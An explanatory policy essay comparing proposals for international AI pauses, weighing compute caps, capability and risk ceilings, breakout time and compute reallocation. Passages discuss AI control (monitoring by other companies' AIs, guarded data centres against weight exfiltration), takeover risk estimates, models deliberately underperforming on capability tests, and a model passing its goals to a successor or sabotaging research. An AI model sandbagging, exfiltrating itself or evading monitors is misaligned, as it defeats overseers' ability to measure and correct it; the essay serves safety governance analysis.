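The plan in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan A to distinguish it from four alternatives, starts that way. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) sets it out year by year. After the United States and China make their deal in 2029, owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare major hardware purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training runs stop. Companies can keep running existing models while engineers fit data centres with devices that check that nobody is training new ones. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined.

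Development resumes in 2030 under rules the members have agreed on. They slow down whenever they must to be confident of safety. Customers' use of AI stays private, but companies publish almost all their AI research, which lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The members raise the capability ceiling until 2035, when the second pause begins, and regulators start to loosen the limits again in 2040.

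The first pause ends when verification works, the period of rising ceilings ends when AI reaches expert level, and the second pause ends when there is confidence in alignment. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the second pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved in 2040. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that people should be willing to wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs advise it.

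He also says the second pause comes at expert level because such systems would be close enough to today's that current alignment methods, which partly work, might still partly work. If the methods fail, the plan falls back on control, which means getting useful work out of an AI while preventing it from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The AIs would stay in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies would monitor them. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

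Alignment is only part of the reason for the design. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan addresses five problems, in order of priority: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, unemployment, and terrorists with biological weapons. Published research lets outsiders see what values a company trains into its models. If many companies reach expert level together, no single company controls all the artificial experts. A plan concerned only with alignment would have less need to publish research or to have many companies advance together.

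The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of", but its authors do not expect governments to adopt it. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance of adoption between 3% and 15%. All five think a race at nearly full speed is the most likely outcome, at 25% to 50%. Rodriguez and Cox give the authors' range as 5% to 20%, but that range includes anything similar to Plan A.

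Adopting the plan would still leave a large risk. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates that if governments attempt it from early 2029, there is a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, which implies a 28% risk of one, and a 42% chance of a great future. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo cited a roughly 15% chance that the plan ends in total catastrophe. Both estimates could be right if some takeovers leave most people alive. Greenblatt (2025), who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, had put the risk of takeover at 7% for an earlier ten-year international slowdown that he also called Plan A. These are personal judgements, and the gap between 7% and 28% for two broadly similar plans shows how uncertain they are.

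The table compares the four designs. The MIRI row describes its fourth stage, when the halt takes effect.

| Design | What stops first | What may continue | Length | Route to resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | The model that failed a test, and similar models | Work on unrelated models, and repairs to the failed one | No fixed length; repeats after each failure | The model passes harder tests |
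| A Narrow Path | AI that people cannot control | AI that people can control | At least 20 years | Stable international institutions, then a science of safe AI |
| MIRI agreement | The largest training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Existing models, smaller training runs and narrow applications | Unlimited, possibly decades | Governments judge that the alignment problem is solved |
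| Plan A | All new training runs | Use of existing models | About one year, then about five years from 2035 | Working verification; later, high confidence in alignment |

The designs also differ on whether national or international measures come first. *A Narrow Path* starts with national laws, while in Plan A national measures come after the deal with China. Kokotajlo has had second thoughts about Plan A's order, and changing it would make the two plans more similar.

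### The case for and against a long halt

The AI Futures Project calls a long halt Plan S, for shutdown. *A Narrow Path* and MIRI's agreement are both plans of this kind. In the group's own version, which Hamamoto describes, governments agree on a worldwide moratorium, check that nobody uses existing chips for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. Existing models keep running, and the public can use about twice as much AI because compute shifts from training. Although the group recommends Plan A, it calls Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A" in the discussion of its announcement. Its preferred version of Plan S would stop capability development for at least three to five years, then resume it more slowly than under Plan A.

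It prefers Plan A mainly because it expects agreements to break down. Lifland estimates a 35% to 40% chance that a deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years, with a wide margin of error. If that risk stayed constant, an agreement would have only about a 15% chance of still working after the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for. If only outright dissolution counts, which he thinks is half the risk, the chance rises to about 44%. The risk may fall as an agreement ages and the parties get used to it, but a plan that takes decades would still need an agreement far more durable than the one Lifland expects.

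If an agreement is likely to fail, it matters what the parties have gained by then. After three years of Plan A, they would have done three years of safety research with steadily better AI, whereas under Plan S they would have spent that time studying the models that existed when the halt began.

But the fragility of agreements also counts against Plan A. In the group's own timeline for an unrestrained race, superintelligence comes about a year after AI automates coding, and only a few months after AI reaches the level of top experts. If the agreement collapsed in 2036, Plan A would have left dozens of companies within months of superintelligence. Kokotajlo says a race that resumed after several years might also have ten or a hundred times as much compute. Plan A calls for destroying the new data centres if the deal breaks down, but the parties would have to do this when they trust each other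 least. If Plan S collapsed, the race would resume with less advanced AI.

It is also not known which plan makes the deal more likely to collapse. Lifland guesses, without confidence, that Plan S does, because better AI could help people develop technology that stabilises the deal. Critics answer that "train nothing more capable" is a natural limit for countries to keep, and that once they have jointly exceeded it, any later limit looks arbitrary. More capable AI would also give each party more to gain by cheating.

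### Whether near-human AI can do the safety research

The case for Plan A also depends on how much the AIs would contribute to alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough to solve alignment if only people did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers could solve it in a few years if they thought a hundred times faster than people and were honest about their results.

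MIRI's team doubts both parts of this. The first AIs at human level may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The plan also needs AIs that are already aligned or safely under control, and the team considers each unlikely and hard to confirm. Other critics add that the tasks AI does well, or soon will, are not the ones holding alignment research back.

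Plan A's supporters would first use control to get limited work out of AIs they do not trust, then use that work to make the next ones more honest. This is a reasonable reply for research that people can check, such as an experiment that another laboratory can repeat. It is much weaker for a theory of how to align superintelligence, where a plausible mistake might survive every check until someone relied on it. For such theories, Plan A's regulators would have to tell good research from bad before alignment is a settled science.

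Lifland's published estimates cannot settle the dispute because they leave out Plan S. Lifland estimates that Plan A would allow a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 in a race. But most people who favour a pause already agree with the group that Plan A is better than racing, and disagree with it about whether Plan A is better than Plan S.

Supporters of a long halt also need to explain how people would use the time. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, some supporters wanted to use it to raise human intelligence by biological means, so that smarter people could work on the problem. One of the scenario's authors replied that doing this for most of the world is almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. That is longer than most supporters of a halt expect to need, and far longer than Lifland expects an agreement to last. The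 author also pointed out that smarter people might build superintelligence faster. Even without such methods, a halt would give governments time to improve public debate and monitoring, and to make developers responsible for proving that their systems are safe.

### Simple rules and difficult judgements

Plan S is easier to run than Plan A. Its central rule is that nobody trains more capable AI until there is very strong agreement that it would be wise. Under Plan A, regulators must repeatedly decide how far to raise the capability ceiling, while companies and governments press them to keep going. The authors accept that well-meaning officials without much expertise would be less likely to get Plan S wrong.

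Plan A also creates many more chances of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that 24 companies run expert-level AIs for five years, and that each has a 0.5% chance per year of a serious failure of control. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one failure is about 45%. One failure need not be a catastrophe, because other companies' AIs would be watching and the data centres would have their own defences. But the companies would have published their methods and would probably use many of the same ones, so a single flaw could affect several companies at once.

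On the other hand, Plan A offers people more in return for accepting limits. Alexander argues that AI at the level of top experts could cure diseases and make everyone richer within a decade, which would give people who want rapid progress a reason to support the agreement. The same stage would bring enormous upheaval. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and most people live on a government dividend. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that an economy can grow by 50% in one year, as the scenario's does in 2032. Slower growth would mean less upheaval but also less money to maintain public support.

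Progress would also continue under Plan S. Kokotajlo thinks AI frozen at today's level would still change society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. For someone who believes that, the wealth expected from Plan A is a weak reason to take the additional risk.

### Whether Plan A leaves research too free

Critics say Plan A does too little to stop people from discovering better algorithms, which would weaken its limits on hardware. According to MIRI's team, the computation needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen about threefold every year. At that rate, a dangerous model that needed 100,000 chips to train today would need about 400 of the same chips in five years and two in ten, given the same training time. MIRI's agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 advanced chips unmonitored, so within a decade anyone with a small cluster could train such a model without inspectors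 knowing. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

This is why the team would ban research as well as training, although it thinks restricting research is normally a bad idea. In the AI Futures Project's version of Plan S, a similar ban slows progress at least tenfold, as AI research becomes taboo, like human cloning. At a tenfold slowdown, ten years of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 instead of 59,000. A halt of several decades is hardly possible without a ban about that effective.

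A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement calls Plan A's rule on publishing research a serious mistake, arguing that AI has advanced mostly through researchers sharing their discoveries freely, as Google did with the transformer. The critic would let only people with security clearance see advanced AI research, punish anyone who passed it on, and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. The critic also says that Plan A does nothing to slow the search for more efficient algorithms.

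Defenders of Plan A replied that this is overstated. Under the plan, members steer progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot take back an idea once it is known. They can also agree to ban a line of research once they have seen it. Kokotajlo's group thinks secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it is open to stricter limits if there is the political will and a way to reduce that harm. Another participant objected that, under the critic's own scheme, both governments would know if researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, and each could use it in secret. The critic accepted that this would probably still end in extinction, but defended the restrictions as a way to gain time.

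Plan A does address algorithms, then, but it depends on regulators recognising a dangerous idea after it has become public. It also partly undermines its own control of algorithms by letting compute grow. One participant estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having compute for experiments, and in the scenario the world's compute grows to the equivalent of 60 billion advanced chips by 2034. Someone who worked on the scenario for months prefers a variant called Plan A*, in which governments severely restrict the supply of compute and let research continue at the slower pace that results, and thinks it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The variant would avoid most of the restrictions on speech, but it would leave far less compute for AIs to do safety research.

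### Choosing between them after the first pause

In both Plan A and Plan S, governments begin by stopping large training runs, locating the chips and letting companies keep serving customers. MIRI's agreement, like the version of Plan S that the AI Futures Project prefers, also ends with superintelligence. Governments could therefore start the first pause and wait to choose between the two plans until it is time to resume.

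By the end of the halt, governments would know whether inspectors can detect forbidden training and whether the other side keeps its word. They could also have measured how much existing models contribute to safety research when companies give them enough compute. If the inspections work and the models produce results that experts can confirm, there is a good case for allowing a slightly higher ceiling. If the inspections work but the models help little, governments lose less by extending the halt. If the inspections do not work, a rising ceiling would be even harder to enforce than a ban.

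A first pause of one year may be too short for a real choice. Companies would keep their staff, data centres and investors ready for the restart. Critics of Plan A also think it would take several years to turn an industry built for speed into one that treats each new model as a hazard. A longer first pause would address that concern, but it would use up more of the agreement's uncertain lifespan before the safety research speeds up.

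Governments cannot put off the decision about publishing research, however. If companies publish their methods during the first pause, the methods will stay public even if governments then choose a long halt. Governments that at first share the research only with inspectors and approved scientists from each country can still publish it later. Plan A favours reversible steps, and by that principle the restriction should come first, even though it would leave outsiders less able to check what the companies are doing.

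## Setting the limit that applies in each stage

Governments have to turn either a long halt or a rising limit into a rule that companies can follow and inspectors can check. They can restrict the inputs to AI development, such as computation, or its outputs, such as a model's abilities or the danger it creates. Inputs are easier to count, but they become a worse guide to danger as methods improve. Abilities and danger are closer to what governments care about, but much harder to measure.

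### Stopping frontier training

The easiest limit to check is a complete stop to training, with companies using their chips only to serve customers, but rival countries may want stronger proof that training has ended. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a last resort in which states switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. The AI Futures Project thinks an international stop with no preparation might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. Customers would then lose much of their access to existing models.

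Existing models can become more capable during a stop. Some perform better when they have longer to work on a problem, so cheaper inference makes the same model more useful. A customer could also use a company's model to generate and grade practice problems, then sell them back to the company for training after the pause. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. These gaps matter little over a few months, and the group treats the stop as a temporary measure until better rules are ready.

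A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post disputes that the US government could impose such a stop almost immediately. The reader points out that no existing statute mentions training runs or compute allocation, and estimates that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another reader replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both could be right, since how fast Congress acts depends on whether politicians see an emergency. Either way, Congress would act faster if someone had already drafted the bill.

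### Capping the compute in a training run

A cap on training compute lets companies keep training models as long as each training run stays under a fixed total of arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

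These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. MIRI's team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it limits computation, which inspectors can estimate in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) favors compute limits over capability limits because tests for dangerous capabilities cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of.

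The effect of a limit depends on which computation counts towards it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns against counting only the main training process and leaving out repeated computation and abandoned versions, because developers could then hide a substantial part of their work. If a company trains ten versions of a model, using the same amount of computation for each, and counts only the best one, it reports a tenth of what it used. MIRI's draft also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best settings. Its method of counting operations gives companies no advantage for switching to less precise arithmetic.

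A developer could also spread one large run across many small clusters that inspectors do not monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of such clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious data traffic. Governments could lower the size at which monitoring begins, but inspectors would then have to find and watch many more small sites.

### How fast a compute cap loses its effect

As algorithms and data improve, a fixed compute cap permits stronger models every year. MIRI's draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, but most later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about tenfold, but its individual results range from twofold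 to 400-fold, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold, which would halve the compute needed about every two months.

Some of this algorithmic progress may depend on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers who compared models over time could therefore have credited new ideas with gains that came from growing compute. By this account, algorithms improved only about 2.2-fold a year at a scale of 10²³ FLOP, and a cap on compute would also slow their improvement.

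However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result at 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks better data explains much of the progress, and points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Under a cap, companies could continue to work on data, and could also train small models on the answers of larger ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using about 3% of the training compute. A cap would prevent developers from training new, larger models to copy from, but the existing ones would remain.

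For each rate, the table shows how long until a run at the cap can produce a model that needs 100 times as much compute today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time until the cap permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | MIRI's draft treaty | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's later estimate | 1.1 years |

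Regulators could keep lowering the compute cap, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests to decide when. If a model matched the capability of earlier models with less compute than any of them had used, regulators would lower the cap accordingly. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

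The cap cannot be lowered indefinitely. If it has to fall tenfold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would drop to 10²² after two years, and sixteen chips can do that much computation in a week. Without restrictions on research, a cap is therefore useful mainly for a stage of a year or two.

### Measuring capability directly

A ceiling on measured capability covers improvements from any source, including better algorithms. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and adding private tests that companies cannot prepare for. Outside testers would also need access to unreleased models. The AI Futures Project would give more weight to dangerous abilities, particularly the ability to automate AI research. Otherwise, a model's general score could stay below the ceiling while one of those abilities rose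 well above it.

The main difficulty is that a company can find out that a model exceeds the ceiling only after training it. Deleting the model may not help by then. Barnett notes that the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which is easy to copy, and that a state may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing the model during training. MIRI's draft gives them access to versions saved partway through and lets them order a pause if the results look worrying. A compute cap on each run would also limit how far the model could overshoot the ceiling.

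Companies normally want high scores, and some train their models to do well on benchmarks, but a ceiling would give them a reason to make a model look weaker than it is. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could often detect this by giving the model a little extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out abilities it already has. AI auditors could also search a company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. The government would need people who can run these checks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

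Governments can also use the score to limit how quickly capability rises. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, which prohibits rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research so that progress stays closer to its historic pace. Regulators could apply this by raising the ceiling on the score by a set amount each year and stopping any company that exceeds it.

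### Using only older models for AI research

The AI Futures Project also proposes a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. Companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. They could still train and sell newer models. Nine months is the group's best guess.

The rule's effect depends on how quickly a company finishes new models. If it finished one generation a year, its researchers would use the previous generation for nine months and the current one for the other three. If it finished one every month, they would be using models nine generations behind the newest. The rule therefore has a modest effect on ordinary progress and a large one on a fast takeoff. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself might accept it, because they would expect it to have little effect.

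The delay would also postpone the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. And the public would use each model before the company's researchers did, which would give other institutions more time to react.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objects that it would be hard to define the end of training. Companies often keep adjusting a model after its release. If the nine-month wait begins with the first finished version, a company can keep improving the model during the wait. If every adjustment restarts the wait, even a small security fix adds another nine months. Regulators could exempt minor changes, but they would have to decide how much extra training counts as minor.

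Auditors would also have to watch how companies use their models and decide what counts as AI research. Exceptions for safety testing would be useful, but they would create more disputes. If the rule covers only frontier companies in one country, their foreign competitors could also buy access to a new model and immediately use it for research.

The same reader worries that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. Ordinary customer use would provide some of that feedback, but it would reveal little about how a model behaves when it helps build its successor, where a hidden fault could do the most harm. Safety researchers could study that behavior in controlled experiments, but only if regulators granted the exceptions that make the rule harder to enforce.

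### Capping the risk itself

A risk ceiling would limit danger directly, rather than through proxies such as compute, test scores or the age of a model. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, several outside assessors would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause a catastrophe. Regulators would combine the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a fixed level.

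The group prefers a risk ceiling, if governments can run it well, because companies would slow down most when the danger is greatest. A rule that reserves a fixed share of compute for customers instead gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. A risk ceiling also rewards precautions other than delay. For example, if a company catches a model trying to pass on its own goals to its successor, withdrawing the model would lower the company's assessed risk, whereas slowing research would leave the model in use. Companies might also agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, since this would lower every company's assessed risk.

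Setting these limits depends on estimates that nobody yet knows how to make reliably. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has published a risk report based on access to AI companies, but the report contains no numerical estimates. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post add that companies gave METR access voluntarily and can withdraw it. One reader suggests giving assessors a legal right to enter unannounced, as bank examiners can.

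A risk ceiling is also easier to abuse than a compute cap, which sets the same limit for everyone and makes breaches easy to document. A government could press assessors to give a bad score to a company it dislikes, and the company would struggle to prove bias. Under a risk ceiling, companies might also meet the limit each month while neglecting alignment research that would take years to produce results.

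### How 1% a month follows from the example

In the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Risk ceilings reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group says, this means a risk of roughly 1% a month for each. All the inputs are judgements. The footnote to the 1% figure covers how to define a takeover and omits the calculation, which is easy to reconstruct.

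Monthly risks do not simply add up to the total probability, because a takeover can happen only once. What adds up is the cumulative hazard, H, which is related to the total probability P by

P = 1 − e^(−H), so H = −ln(1 − P).

For a 40% risk, H is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. Dividing this equally among three companies gives each 0.17, and spreading each share over 18 months gives about 0.0095, or 0.95% a month. The published figure of roughly 1% is therefore correct for an 18-month takeoff.

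But the ceiling is partly meant to lengthen takeoff. The group estimates elsewhere in the post that domestic pacing could gain at most about a year. A takeoff of 30 months would lower the limit to 0.17 divided by 30, or 0.57% a month. If regulators kept the limit at 1% a month for all 30 months and each company used its full allowance, the total risk would be about 60%, eliminating most of the intended reduction from 75%.

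The number of companies matters just as much. Six companies at 1% a month would create a risk of about 66% over 18 months. With 24 companies, each would have to stay near 0.12% a month to keep the total at 40%. Regulators would therefore need to cap the total risk for the whole period, and each new company would reduce the share available to the others. They could still vary the monthly limit, since the group expects the early months to be safer. With three companies and the same 40% total, if each ran a risk of 0.5% a month during the first year, it could run about 1.8% a month in the last six months.

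Even 1% is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The group compares it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight hour. Spread over the hours in a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate. The group still thinks companies might find 1% extremely hard to achieve during a fast takeoff.

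Assessors also probably cannot tell a 0.57% risk from a 0.95% one, although the choice between those limits greatly changes the outcome. They would be better at judging whether one company is clearly more dangerous than another, or whether a particular safeguard works. A ceiling would be more useful if it came with fixed requirements, such as a tested plan for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected.

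### Moving from simple limits to difficult ones

The AI Futures Project recommends introducing the limits in order of difficulty. Governments would start with a complete stop, then move to either the nine-month rule or minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, and finally adopt risk ceilings. They could skip the stop if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. In this order, auditors would start by checking how companies use their chips, which would help them get to know the companies' systems before they had to estimate risk.

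It also means that regulators would rely more on judgement as models became more dangerous. The assessors might be wrong or give in to pressure just when the danger was greatest. The group itself warns that a badly run risk ceiling could displace limits that are harder to cheat. Governments could guard against this by keeping a simpler limit as a backup, such as a compute cap that applies even when assessors judge a company's risk to be low. This would sometimes block a safe model, which seems reasonable while the assessors have no record of success.

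### Setting limits by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026, ahead of a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would set limits according to breakout time. Breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to a forbidden capability. The forbidden capabilities would be fully autonomous recursive self-improvement and the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons.

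This approach follows the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Its limits on centrifuges, enrichment and stockpiles together produced that delay, known as breakout time. Breakout time for AI would also depend on several things, mainly the strongest permitted model and the number of chips one organisation may hold. Governments could allow a stronger model if they allowed fewer chips. If someone leaked a more efficient algorithm, governments could restore the delay by lowering either limit.

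This approach deals with a weakness of ordinary capability ceilings. A model under the ceiling may be harmless but still so useful for AI research that a covert project could use it to reach the dangerous level before anyone noticed. The closer the ceiling is to that level, the less time the project would need. This breakout time has to be longer than the time other parties need to detect a violation and respond.

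The proposal aims for an estimated breakout time of two to three years, to keep the true figure at least one year even if the estimate is off by about a factor of three. Published estimates of algorithmic progress alone imply that closing a hundredfold gap in compute would take anywhere from 1.1 to 5.7 years, a factor of five. A covert project would have fewer researchers than the whole industry, which should slow it down, but nobody has measured by how much.

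The target may also be out of reach without large cuts in hardware. The proposal puts full recursive self-improvement only one to two years away at current rates. It suggests deleting GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest recent models by destroying their weights, the internal numbers that make up a model. But anyone can keep a copy of a model whose developer has published its weights, and the proposal puts the best of these open-weight models only six to eight months behind the frontier. Even perfect deletion, which Barnett's point about copies makes doubtful, would therefore raise the breakout time to between 1.5 and 2.7 years.

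Cuts in hardware could add much more time. According to MIRI's draft treaty, if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that supply them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Growth in hardware shortens the time. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A restrains software from about 2030 while the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. A ceiling that gave two years' warning in 2030 might give far less by 2033, even if no one had trained a stronger model.

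Breakout time is therefore more useful as a check on other limits than as a rule for companies, which cannot readily measure their own. Governments could estimate it every few months and tighten the compute cap or the capability ceiling if it became too short. The table shows one way to combine the limits in a sequence with two pauses.

| Stage | Main limit | Limit behind it | What inspectors check | Main weakness |
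|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the first pause | Complete stop to frontier training | Chips switched off | Whether chips are training models or have power | Existing models become cheaper and more useful |
| Cautious restart | Cap on training compute | Return to a complete stop | Operations in each run | Better algorithms and data weaken the cap within a few years |
| Rising ceilings | Measured capability, with the nine-month rule for research | Compute cap on each run | Test scores and the age of models used in research | Deliberate underperformance, and disputes over when training ended |
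| Approach to expert-level AI | Ceiling on total risk, divided among companies | Capability ceiling | Assessors' estimates and the safeguards behind them | Error and political pressure |
| Second pause | Complete stop to training stronger models | Fewer permitted chips if breakout time becomes too short | Chip use and estimated breakout time | Models are already close to the forbidden level |

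## Redirecting compute and research

A limit on training leaves a company with the same chips, staff and money. Unless the plan redirects these resources, the company will use them in whatever way helps it most when the limit ends. It can generate practice data, test new algorithms on small models, or sell more inference to pay for new data centres. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

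A delay can achieve little by itself, as the example of Amodei's company, Anthropic, shows. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. But Anthropic continued its research during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

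Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) uses the term "software overhang" for the unused improvements that build up while a training run waits. Rivals may steal these improvements in the meantime. Six weeks may still have been useful for security, but they gave the rest of the world almost no extra time.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

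In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed telling companies how to divide their compute. For example, they would have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, which includes training, experiments and running AI systems that help with the research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

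The safety share stops companies from selling all the compute they free up. But capability research would effectively get more than its 5% of compute. The group assumes in its modelling that the published safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective share 10%. If safety research were half as useful for capability as ordinary capability research, the effective share would be 17.5%.

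Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If research takes two-thirds of a company's compute, that is about 4% of the total, and a 25% minimum would increase it about sixfold. Safety teams would need many more people and experiments to use that much compute well.

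The AI Futures Project would therefore start the minimum at about 5% of all compute, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability. Regulators would raise the minimum once the rule was producing safety results without too much progress in capability.

A promise to spend compute on safety is worth little if nobody can check it. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024, and outsiders had no way to check how much of the compute the team had received.

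### Audited disclosures and a cap on capability research

Larsen and Dean's November proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would first have companies log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals. An outside auditor would check the figures. Once the disclosures worked, companies or governments could cap the share of compute that goes to capability research.

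Their sample disclosure shows how the division might change. The figures are an illustration and do not come from a particular company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
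| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capability allocation, which falls from 66% to 20%. Of those 46 percentage points, 32 go to customers and only seven to research with little effect on capability. That category includes safety research and possibly other work, so safety research gets at most 11% of compute, less than half the August minimum. The classifiers get the other seven points, but their compute stays at about a fifth of what customers use, so the increase lets them check more requests but not necessarily check each one better.

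A company may not be able to move its chips this freely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". But Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that is poorly suited to them. A company would also need customers for more than twice as many requests, and might have to lower its prices to attract them.

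*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the longer version on the proposal's website, explains the accounting. For each research job, the log records who ran it, which code and data it used, which type of chip it ran on and for how long. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and staff then classify the jobs, and the company publishes a report, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

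Dean and Larsen do not think this basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think further auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than it admits. An error that large would weaken a cap but not make it useless. Dean and Larsen also want companies to make the disclosures in financial reports or under regulation, where a false statement would carry real penalties.

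### What a year's delay depends on

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a longer-lasting agreement such as Plan A or Plan S.

Any such estimate needs an assumption about how much research slows when it loses compute. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

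The calculation also needs the amount of time left at full speed. If T is that time and k is the slowdown, the delay is

D = T × (k − 1).

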